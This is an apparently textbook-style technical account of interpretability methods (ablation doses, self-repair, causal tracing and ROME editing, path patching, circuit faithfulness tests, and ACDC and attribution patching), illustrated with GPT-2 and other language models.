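Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint m is 3, and the contrast Δ, the partner's value minus the statement's own, is −4. Ahmad and colleagues describe any activation v that an experimenter might insert in the run on the true statement as a dose:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its own value of 5. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, which carries no information about which statement is true. A dose of −1 sets it to the partner's value, which is a complete swap.

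Zero ablation has a dose of −1.5 in this example, so it moves the activation further than swapping the two statements would. If the activations were 3.5 and 2.5 instead, its dose would be −6, so the same ablation can be a much larger intervention on one pair than on another. Mean ablation has an average dose near 0 if the reference set is balanced, but its dose was as large as 5.1 on some pairs in the experiments. Under resample ablation, the dose depends on which other prompt supplies the value.

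#### The nested intervention

To see how a later direction responds to the core, Ahmad and colleagues put one intervention inside another. A direction here is a fixed vector that the model adds to the residual stream in varying amounts, such as the output vector of one neuron. The procedure has three steps:

1. Set the core to a dose λ on the statement, and to the mirror-image value on its partner. At a dose of 0.5, the core in the example is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one.
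2. In this altered model, record the later direction's activation on the partner.
3. Insert that activation into the altered run on the original statement, and measure how far the margin falls.

The fall in the margin is the direction's contribution, E(λ). A positive value means that the direction supports the right verdict, and a negative value means that it opposes it. Ahmad and colleagues propose that the contribution lies on a straight line:

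E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is what the direction contributes from information that reaches it by routes other than the core. The slope γ is how strongly the core's signal affects the verdict through this direction. Ahmad and colleagues call the direction a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if γ is positive.

The compensating unit, c, acts as a counterweight to a. If a is 1 on a prompt and 0 on its partner, the procedure gives c a contribution of −2λ at dose λ, so "own" is 0 and γ is −2. Unit c copies a at every dose, subtracting 2 in the intact network and contributing nothing at a dose of 0. If c were a spare that switched on only after a failure, its contribution would instead stay flat at first and then rise as the dose fell.

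One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B was a real counterweight. It contributed about −2.9 to the margin in the intact model and about −0.5 after a complete swap of the core, so it still opposed the verdict, but less strongly. It began to support the verdict only at doses beyond a complete swap.

#### How well the lines fit

Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 for 81 directions downstream of the core. They count 68 of these, 52 counterweights and 16 relays, as following the law. They then used the lines to predict contributions at doses of 0.5 and −0.5, which they had left out of the fitting. The R², the share of variance the predictions explained, ranged from 0.65 in Mistral to 0.91 in Llama.

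A direction counts among the 68 if its slope differs reliably from zero, even if its response isn't straight. The test doses lie between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve should do well. A quadratic curve through the same points had less than a sixth of the straight line's squared error. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the test shows the response is smooth but not that it is straight, though the curvature is small.

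Evidence from the weights suggests that the connection exists before any ablation. Directions tended to have steeper slopes when the weights through which they read the stream more closely matched the core's output vector, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But the match predicted a direction's contribution in the intact model about equally well, so it isn't specific to the slope.

#### The same test on GPT-2 Small

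Ahmad and colleagues repeated the procedure on the sentences about Mary and John, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. They tested ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Two barely responded. The tenth, head 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when they also controlled head 10.7, which it depends on.

Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, while the slopes of the seven backup heads in the test summed to only −0.32. According to Ahmad and colleagues, McDougall and colleagues had shown that head 10.7 suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. Much of the apparent backup may therefore be this one head suppressing the right name less when the name movers stop promoting it. The comparison with the original knockout isn't exact, because Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers and this test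 left head 10.0 free to respond.

Head 10.0 also shows that a negative slope doesn't always mean opposition. It is a name mover that directly raises the score of the right name, but its slope is −0.05. A head that helps a little, and helps more as the others weaken, also has a negative slope, and most people would call it a backup. The results are good evidence against a sudden switch in the directions tested, but they don't rule out gradual compensation.

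#### Limits of the dose account

The lines hold only between doses of −1 and 1, the range between the core's natural values on the two statements. Ordinary ablations often fall outside this range, as mean ablation of head 9.6 did on 40% of sentence pairs, so the law doesn't cover many of the experiments it is supposed to explain.

Ahmad and colleagues also chose their directions because the output vectors promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie". The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may therefore be weak evidence about the rest of the model. Their main evidence comes from one task, with the answer read at a single token. They say that their account doesn't exclude a component that is unconnected to the core in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation.

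When activations were swapped for their partners' values, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated for removing heads. The two results are compatible because swapping an activation doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream, whereas removing a head often does.

### What compensation does to an importance score

Ablating a single head measures what the model loses after compensation, so it can rank heads incorrectly by their contribution to the intact model. For example, a head that contributes 0.5 directly and has self-repair of 0.3 scores 0.2. A head that contributes 0.3 and has no self-repair scores 0.3, so it looks more important. The ablation ranking is still the right one for pruning, since the model loses less without the first head.

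Rushing and Nanda think the problem is less serious for researchers who only want to know which components belong in a circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate may not change which ones are included. The risk is greater for borderline components, and for narrow tasks where the repair is nearly complete, as it is for the name movers, which Wang and colleagues found by measuring direct effects.

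Removing the compensating component as well sometimes corrects the score, depending on how the compensation works. The table shows the output with the compensating unit and with a strict spare, which supplies 1 only if a is missing.

| Experiment | Strict spare | Compensating unit |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 1 | 1 |
| Remove a | 1 | 0 |
| Remove a and the later unit | 0 | 0 |
| Remove a, hold the later unit at its original value | 0 | −2 |

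Removing a and the spare together lowers the output by 1, which is what a was contributing. Removing a and the compensating unit c together also lowers the output by 1, the same as removing a alone, even though a's direct contribution is 3. To measure that direct contribution, the researcher has to remove a while holding c at its original value. If normalisation causes the compensation, there is no second component to remove, and the researcher has to hold the scaling factor fixed.

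Joint ablation also has to include the parts that compensate, because removing several parts of the same mechanism can increase the compensation. Ahmad and colleagues swapped the two core neurons in Gemma-2-9B, separately and together, and measured the average response of 12 directions that opposed the verdict. The average response was 0.13 for swapping one neuron, 0.34 for the other and 0.43 for both.

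## Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL by activation patching

Ablating a component removes everything it contributes on a prompt, so a drop in performance doesn't show which information mattered. On "The Colosseum is in", a component might carry the identity of the landmark, the language of the sentence or the fact that the sentence is about a location. Activation patching can separate these because the researcher chooses how the clean and corrupted prompts differ. For this prompt, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" to test where the model processes the landmark, and from "Il Colosseo è dentro" to test where it stores the language. Patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" finds the part that determines which attribute the model recalls.

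### Three runs on one prompt

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to find out where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The model has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They called the method causal tracing, and it needs three runs. On the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right continuation is "Seattle", it works as follows:

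1. Clean run: run the model on the prompt and save the activations at every layer and token position.
2. Corrupted run: add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, "The Space Needle", before they enter the first layer. The model can no longer identify the subject, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Patched run: repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with its clean value. Let the later layers respond, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

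Repeating the third run for every layer and position produces a map of the activations that can bring the fact back. The recovery is easier to compare between prompts as a share of what the corruption destroyed:

restoration score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference between "Seattle" and a wrong city is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The score is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, 1 means it restored the clean result, and a negative score means it lowered the logit difference below that of the corrupted run. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) apply the same formula to the logit of the right answer and call the result "faithfulness". Other researchers use that word for how well a whole circuit reproduces a model's behaviour.

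Causal tracing adapts causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* earlier used this method to study gender bias in language models. It treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables and found the effects concentrated in a small part of the network. In causal tracing, the cause is the change to the subject and the intermediate variable is the restored activation, so Meng and colleagues call the recovered probability the indirect effect. The restoration score is this indirect effect divided by the total effect of the corruption.

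### The early site and the late site

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They used noise with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors and drew it ten times for each prompt. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points after rounding. The table shows the largest average recoveries, and its last column divides each by the total effect.

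| Restored activations | Token position | Recovery (points) | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at layer 15 | Last token of the subject | 8.7 | 47% |
| MLP outputs of ten layers around layer 17 | Last token of the subject | 6.6 | 35% |
| Attention outputs of ten layers | Last token of the subject | 1.6 | 9% |
| Attention outputs of ten layers around layer 32 | Last token of the prompt | 8.0 | 43% |

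The shares needn't add up to 100%, because the same information can pass through several of these places. The first figure is less certain than it looks, because an appendix to the paper implies an average recovery of about 6.5 points.

The recovery at the last token of the prompt was unsurprising, because the model computes its answer from that position. Meng and colleagues had not expected the recovery many layers earlier, at the last token of the subject. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", this token is "le", the end of "Needle". At that point the model has not yet processed "is in downtown", which shows that the answer should be a location.

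Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 restores everything the earlier layers added at that position, so a high score there doesn't mean that layer 15 supplied the fact. The restored state also need not contain the finished answer. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) copied one layer-20 state from "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into a prompt about the Colosseum, and the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". But when they converted the copied state directly into token scores, "France" ranked first and "Paris" third, so later layers presumably still had to determine the city.

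To find out which components supply the fact, Meng and colleagues repeated the tracing with the MLPs at the subject's last token frozen at their corrupted outputs. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. Freezing the attention outputs produced no such contrast between lower and higher layers. The middle MLPs therefore seem necessary for the clean information in the early layers to have an effect, and the states at higher layers already include those MLPs' output.

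Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add facts about it to the residual stream. Attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also proposed that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

Some prompts differed from the average. For "Windows Media Player", restoring the activations at the last word had little effect, and the decisive information about the manufacturer came from "Windows". When the model predicted where Madame de Montesson died, it relied mainly on "Madame", which suggests that it was guessing from her title more than recalling a fact about her. The same general pattern appeared in models from 334 million to 20 billion parameters, although attention at the subject's last token mattered more in the two largest, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX.

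### Editing the traced layers

If a middle MLP stores a fact, changing that MLP's weights should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats an MLP's down-projection matrix W as a memory. The activations of the MLP's hidden neurons form a key k, and the matrix returns the value Wk. To replace a fact, ROME finds the key k* that the subject produces and an output v* that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes the matrix to

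Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. The matrix C records which keys are common in ordinary text, so that the change alters the outputs for those keys as little as possible.

A memory with one output and two equally common keys shows the effect. If W is the row (2, 7), the key (1, 0) returns 2 and the key (0, 1) returns 7. To make the first key return 5, ROME adds 3 to the first weight and leaves the second unchanged, so the second key still returns 7. Real keys overlap, so an edit to one subject can affect others.

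Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to hold false facts, such as Pierre Curie working in medicine. Across 7,500 of these facts, the edited model preferred the new answer to the old one every time, and it did so on 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, it preferred the correct answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits carried over to paraphrases best when made at the subject's last token and around layer 18. This was close to the peak in the tracing results, and Meng and colleagues took it as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

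This agreement, however, is between averages. If tracing locates individual facts, a fact that seems to be stored in layer 5 should be easier to change there than a fact that seems to be stored in layer 20. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters) reproduces correctly. For each fact, they calculated a restoration score at every layer, patching five MLPs at a time. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at nine different layers, one layer at a time, and measured each edit's success as the rise in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise.

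At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between the restoration score and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the restoration scores raised this only to 94.8%.

These percentages are less informative than they seem, because nearly all the edits succeeded. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, layer 28. Scores therefore varied little between facts, which left little for tracing to predict. The large share of variation explained by the layer must come mostly from the failed edits at layer 28.

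But the relation stayed weak where success varied more. The layer explained much less of the variance in whether the new answer carried over to paraphrases (27.9%), and tracing added only 2.4 percentage points. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and changing the answer to the one the model gives when noise is added to the subject. They repeated these experiments with three other editing methods, including MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several layers. Tracing never explained more than another 3.2% of the variance in the main measure of success. Results were similar with a second set of facts and with GPT-2 XL.

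Tracing best predicted how well edits worked when Hase and colleagues made the editing task resemble the tracing experiment. They gave the model a noisy subject and edited the model to produce the true answer anyway. Tracing added its 3.2% in this task, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

### What localisation is for

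According to Hase and colleagues, causal tracing does show where activations carry information about a fact, but not which change to the weights would alter the model's answer most effectively. The best layer to edit can differ from the layer where tracing finds the information, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. If layer 15 adds 3 to the score of "Seattle", an edit that makes layer 5 add 6 to the score of "Paris" can alter the answer without changing anything stored in layer 15.

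The conjecture that any middle MLP could hold any fact also predicts part of this result, since it implies that several layers should be equally good places for an edit, but it doesn't explain why edits succeed so far outside the middle layers. Hase and colleagues suggest that a single edit can override information accumulated over five or ten other layers. They find this surprising because later layers depend heavily on input from earlier ones, and they leave the explanation open.

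These results also give reason for caution about a common way of checking interpretability claims. Researchers often locate a behaviour in a component, change that component, and treat the resulting change in behaviour as confirmation. That result shows the component can influence the behaviour, but unless they compare it with the same change made elsewhere, it doesn't show that the behaviour is located there.

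Tracing did help to improve editing in another way, by drawing attention to the subject's last token. ROME works better on average when it optimises the output at that token than at others. Hase and colleagues accept this but note that nobody had tested it for individual facts.

Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reports reproducing the original maps in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The researchers edited layers 3 to 10, where the effects of freezing the MLPs and freezing the attention outputs differed most. They also compared eight candidate groups of layers by making the same 1,000 edits in each. This comparison is more relevant to choosing where to edit because it measures the success of the edits directly.

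### Noise or a matched prompt

The tracing results depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL, corrupting the prompt either by adding noise to the subject or by replacing it with a similar subject of the same length in tokens, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They used 145 pairs of facts and restored five MLPs at a time at the subject's last token.

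Recovery peaked clearly around layer 16 when the corruption was noise, but the peak was much weaker with matched prompts, whether measured by probability or logit difference. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. The paper doesn't claim that the noise results are an illusion, and on some arithmetic problems in GPT-J the matched prompts gave the sharper peak. But a conclusion about where a model recalls facts is much less secure if its main evidence shrinks when the type of corruption changes.

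One explanation is that noisy token vectors put the model into states that no real text produces. Zhang and Nanda looked for signs of this in GPT-2 Small, using the sentences about Mary and John. Across 500 intact sentences, an average of 58% of the name movers' attention went to the right name. The matched corruption replaced the repeated name with the other one, which made the other name the right answer, and the name movers' attention switched to it. When the researchers instead added noise to the repeated name, the attention split between the two names, 26% on one and 21% on the other. The noise had disrupted how the heads work as well as removing information.

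This also changed how much a patch could restore. Some earlier heads largely determine which name the name movers copy. When Zhang and Nanda restored these heads' clean values, the restoration score was 1.04 with the matched corruption but only 0.49 with noise. A researcher who used only noise could conclude that the heads supply about half of what the name movers need. The noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although that head normally helps by signalling that a name has occurred twice. It reads the noisy token vectors almost directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

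Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and the detailed measurements come from one task in one small model. Adjusting the noise is no easy solution either. Meng and colleagues found that noise with a third of their usual standard deviation barely lowered the probability of the answers, leaving too small a drop to trace.

Matched prompts avoid unnatural inputs, but patching can still combine activations unnaturally. If the residual stream at one layer comes from the Eiffel Tower prompt while the activations at surrounding tokens come from the Colosseum prompt, each activation is from a real run, but the combination may never occur in one. Matched prompts also can't reveal components that treat both prompts alike. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing "Angela Merkel" with "Joe Biden" in a prompt about the country each one leads. Patching can then find the components that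 distinguish the two people, but not those that recognise a question about political leaders or prepare to name a country.

The choice of what to replace therefore determines what the experiment traces. Wong and colleagues wanted to know when a model answering multiple-choice questions picks an option and when it links that option to its letter, so they used one kind of corrupted prompt that changed which letter was correct and another that changed which content was correct. In the sentences about Mary and John, Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name movers when they corrupted only the second occurrence of the repeated name. When they corrupted the two names at the start of the sentence, almost every version of the experiment found all three.

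The comparison between tracing and editing also depends on this choice. Hase and colleagues used noise for nearly all their tracing. They got the same result when they set MLP outputs to zero in a clean run, but they didn't use matched prompts, so tracing with those might still predict edits better.

### Probability or logit difference

Meng and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer, which can make equal contributions to the logits look very different.

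Zhang and Nanda compared the two measures in GPT-2 XL by summing the recovery over all layers at different subject tokens. The table shows the recovery at the last subject token divided by the recovery at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompt | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When noise is used to corrupt the prompt, the last token of the subject looks more important than the middle ones if the effect is measured by probability, but less important if it is measured by logit difference. This is a problem for the claim that GPT-2 XL recalls facts specifically at the last subject token, since the original evidence came from using noise and measuring probability.

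Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In the matched experiment on GPT-2 Small, the corrupted run gave the right name a probability of only 3% on average, so a harmful head could lower it by at most 3 points. Restoring head 11.10, one of the negative name movers, lowered it by 2.2 points. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected only if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a drop of at least 2.7 points. They therefore missed the head when they used probability, but detected it when they used logit difference. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the right name's probability fell to 0.05%, and they detected neither negative name mover using probability.

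### One layer or a window of layers

Meng and colleagues restored ten MLPs at a time because restoring just one usually had a negligible effect. They took this as a sign that the fact builds up over several layers. A result reported for layer 17 is therefore the effect of restoring all ten MLPs in the window around it.

If each of the ten layers contributed independently, the effect of restoring the window should equal the sum of the ten single-layer effects. Zhang and Nanda tested this in GPT-2 XL and found that restoring layers together had a larger effect than the sum. When they corrupted the prompt with noise and measured probability, as in the original experiment, the peak effect of restoring a window was 1.40 times the peak of the summed effects for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten.

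Part of the excess may come from measuring recovery in probability. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the logit difference starts at −2, and each of five layers adds 0.5 whatever the others do. Restoring one layer raises the right answer's probability from 12% to 18%, while restoring all five raises it to 62%. The gain from restoring all five is about 1.6 times the sum of the single-layer gains, even though the layers don't interact. But the window usually recovered at least 20% more across the different measures and kinds of corruption, so the use of probability is unlikely to explain all of the excess.

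Real interactions could account for the rest. When only one MLP's output is restored, the next MLPs still receive a mostly corrupted stream and add corrupted information to it. Restoring the whole window prevents this. The layers may also do something together that none of them can do alone. Zhang and Nanda suggest both possibilities but didn't test which applies. They recommend trying single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

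Windows can also shift the apparent location of a fact. Hase and colleagues point out that a window of ten centred on layer 5 covers layers 1 to 10, while a window centred on layer 1 loses the half that would fall before the first layer. The wider window restores more layers, so it tends to show a larger effect even if the relevant layer is the first one. When they used narrower windows in GPT-J, many of the peaks moved toward the first and last layers.

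### Restoring one part or corrupting one part

Single MLPs may also have small effects because causal tracing only restores activations. In the two pairs worked by hand earlier, restoring one unit finds the redundant units and misses the joint ones, while corrupting one unit does the reverse. Causal tracing is therefore good at finding places that can each bring a fact back, but it can miss MLPs that work only in combination. GPT-2 XL may still need an MLP whose score is near zero. Such an MLP isn't necessarily part of a joint mechanism, though, because a layer that makes one of many small additive contributions also scores low. Corrupting the same MLPs one at a time in the clean run would help separate these two cases, but neither Zhang and Nanda nor Meng and colleagues ran that experiment on facts.

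A high score doesn't measure a component's share of the output, because two redundant components can each score 1. The 47% recovery at layer 15 in GPT-2 XL means only that restoring clean information there, and nowhere else in the corrupted run, undoes that much of the damage on average.

Patching one component at a time can miss the same interactions as any other one-at-a-time method, because it tests each component against a single fixed background, either clean or corrupted. It still improves on zero ablation because it uses values the model actually produced, and a well-chosen pair of prompts makes the question more specific.

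Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking that a proposed set of components is enough by corrupting everything outside the set at once and seeing whether the model still gives the right answer. The test prompts should vary everything the proposed mechanism is supposed to handle. If they vary only the landmark, for instance, a set that leaves out the components that handle the sentence's language can still pass, because those components receive the same information in the clean and corrupted runs.

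## Finding and testing a circuit in GPT-2 Small

Researchers can test whether a set of components is enough to perform a task by corrupting everything outside it, but they first have to find a set worth testing. Wang and colleagues found and tested one for the sentences about Mary and John. Their circuit, the components and connections they claim carry out the task, contains 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads. It is one of the most closely studied circuits in any language model.

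A typical sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues built such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 Small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Three steps would solve the task: find all the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

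### Path patching

Patching a head's output shows how much the head matters, but not which later components pass its effect on. Path patching limits the change to one route, which can lead to just the queries, keys or values of a later head. Each head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position so far, and the match between them sets how much attention each position receives. The head then copies a mix of the values, a third set of vectors, from those positions, weighted by attention.

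To test whether an early head influences the query of a name mover, one of the late heads that copy the right name to the output, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". Save the output of every head in both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again, giving the early head its output from the copy. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, let the MLPs respond, and record the query that the name mover would now compute.
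3. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the name mover's query to the recorded one. Let everything after the name mover respond, and measure how far the logit difference falls.

Wang and colleagues began with the direct routes from each head to the output, which led them to the name movers. They then looked for the heads that influence the name movers, and then for the heads that influence those.

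### How the heads fit together

The search produced seven classes of heads. The table describes what each does in the sentence about the drink.

| Class | Active at | Attends mainly to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went" | first "John" | Record that the preceding word is "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | second "John" | first "John" | Pass on the position of the first "John" |
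| Induction heads | second "John" | "went" | Pass on the same position by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | final "to" | second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | final "to" | names, in varying ways | Take over after ablation of the name movers |

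To test whether name mover heads copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The name movers attend to "Mary" because of four S-inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When Wang and colleagues replaced what all four contribute to the name movers' queries, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", yet their output indicates where the first one is, so they must get that information from earlier heads. Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace this information to the duplicate token heads and the induction heads.

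These earlier heads pass on information about position more than about names. When Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences with different position information, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Using outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions caused less than 8% of that drop.

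The circuit includes more than its 26 attention heads, because Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs in place. They could remove any one MLP after the first without much effect on the task, but the model could not do the task when they removed all of them together. Testing the MLPs one at a time would therefore have suggested that the task needs only the first.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

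Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when only the circuit C is working, and F(M) is the same average for the whole model. They switch heads off by mean ablation, as they did with the name movers.

**Faithfulness** measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the model's, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. This gap was 0.46, while the model's logit difference was 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

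The redundant pair shows why this isn't enough. A circuit containing only a produces the full output of 1, so it is perfectly faithful, although it leaves out b. **Completeness** therefore compares the circuit and the model again after removing the same parts from both. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. If K is a, nothing remains of the circuit and its output is 0, while the model still has b and outputs 1. The score is 1, which exposes the missing unit.

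**Minimality** asks whether the circuit contains parts it doesn't need. Removing each part alone would be a poor test, because it would condemn both redundant units. Wang and colleagues instead look for a set K, not containing the part v, that makes the minimality score large:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

For a circuit that contains both redundant units, let v be a and K be b. The output is 1 without b and 0 without either unit, so a passes with a score of 1.

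A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test completeness only on a sample. When they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, the incompleteness scores were small. They then used a greedy search, which built each subset one head at a time to maximize the score, and found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Something outside the circuit can evidently do much of the task when particular combinations of heads are missing.

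The faithfulness result looks less impressive when compared with that of a simpler circuit, which has 13 heads and leaves out the backup and negative name movers. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the larger circuit's. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the greedy search found similarly large incompleteness scores for both circuits.

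Every head passed the minimality test, though the threshold was low. The test measures how much removing a head changes the logit difference once a suitable set K of other heads, usually the rest of its class, is also removed. The smallest change was about 1% of the original logit difference, or 0.04 logits.

#### Sentences that mention both names twice

If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, mentioning "Mary" twice should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting another mention of "John" instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so adding a sentence doesn't by itself cause the errors.

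This is a successful prediction, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit. The result is also evidence that the three-step algorithm is incomplete. When both names are repeated, the algorithm would discard both and have no name left to output. GPT-2 Small still preferred the right name about 77% of the time, so the model must also use information that the algorithm leaves out.

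### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, which is slow. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates the search over connections. It starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. For each connection, it replaces the activation passing along that connection with the one from a corrupted prompt. If this changes the output by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC drops the connection from the circuit and keeps the replacement in place for the rest of the search.

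Every component in GPT-2 Small can affect all later ones through the residual stream, which gives 2,041 connections when each head and each MLP counts as one sender. Testing them one at a time is slow. In *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026), ACDC took 3.4 to 5.9 hours per run on the two smallest of eight models.

A greedy search can also go wrong when cutting more connections does less damage. In the compensating unit, y = 3a − 2c with c copying a, removing c alone moves the output from 1 to 3, while removing both a and c moves it only from 1 to 0. If the search rejects removing c alone, it never tests removing both.

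In real models, more cuts also don't always do more damage. Senthil Kumar found that accuracy on a subject-verb agreement task could rise as the circuit shrank. The final circuits had a median accuracy of 77.7%, compared with 76.4% for the original models. The point where accuracy first falls is therefore an unreliable guide to how large the circuit should be on such a task.

#### Attribution patching

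Attribution patching estimates the effect of every connection at once. For a component with activation a and an output measure m, such as the logit difference, the score is

(clean a − corrupted a) × ∂m/∂a

The first factor is how much patching would change the activation, and the second is the slope of the output at the clean activation. For a connection, the first factor is the change in the sender's output, and the second is the slope of the model's output with respect to the receiver's input. All these numbers can be computed for a pair of prompts from a clean run, a corrupted run and one backward pass.

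The estimate is accurate only if the slope stays the same over the whole change. In the redundant pair, y = min(1, a + b), each unit's slope is 0 when both are on, so both score 0.

The integrated-gradient form, often called EAP-IG, averages the slope along a path from the corrupted input to the clean one. Suppose both units rise together from 0 to 1, each with activation t, so their sum is 2t. The slope is 1 until t reaches 1/2, because the sum is below the cap, and 0 after that. The average slope is therefore 1/2. Each unit moves by 1, so each scores 1/2, and the two scores add up to the full output.

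The result depends on which units move, as the table shows.

| How the slope is measured | Redundant pair | Joint pair |
|---|---|---|
| With both units on | 0 | 1 |
| With both units off | 1 | 0 |
| Average while both units rise together | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average while one rises and the other stays on | 0 | 1 |

The last row equals the effect of removing one unit alone. This holds for any network, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change between its ends. Li and Subramani describe a version that moves the model's input, so that all units change together. The formula in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead moves one activation while the input stays clean, so it would miss both redundant units. Methods called "integrated gradients" can therefore give opposite results for redundant units.

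Moving all the units together also detects the three units that turn the output on when at least two are active. Removing or restoring one unit at a time missed them. As the three rise together, the output's slope with respect to each unit is 1 for a third of the way and 0 otherwise, so each unit scores 1/3. But the redundant and joint pairs get identical scores, so an average along the path can't distinguish the two kinds of interaction.

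The approximation is rough in practice. On a simplified, 325-connection version of GPT-2 Small, Senthil Kumar compared integrated-gradient scores with the results of patching each connection exactly, and found a rank correlation of 0.545 over 16 examples. Some of the disagreement may be useful, since a method that moves many units together is meant to find effects that single patches miss. For the same reason, researchers need to test the resulting circuit by direct ablation rather than rely on its scores.

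Arora and colleagues tried a faster alternative to integrated gradients called RelP, which treats the nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers and needs one backward pass instead of ten. They used it to choose about 200 MLP neurons for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. These neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it.

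### What a faithfulness score depends on

Miller and colleagues reported in 2024 that faithfulness scores depend on how the experimenter ablates the parts outside the circuit. With the sentences about Mary and John, for example, Wang and colleagues took their averages from sentences with three different names. If they had averaged over sentences in which one name occurs twice, the replacement values would still have signalled that a name was repeated, and the heads that detect repetition could have looked unnecessary.

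Senthil Kumar saw much larger effects when models completed the documentation of a Python function. Replacing the missing activations with averages, instead of values from a corrupted prompt, reduced the accuracy of a 64-connection circuit in Gemma-3-1B to zero. The same happened to a 512-connection circuit in Llama-3.2-3B, but a circuit of equal size in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 92%. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the researcher states the replacement values.

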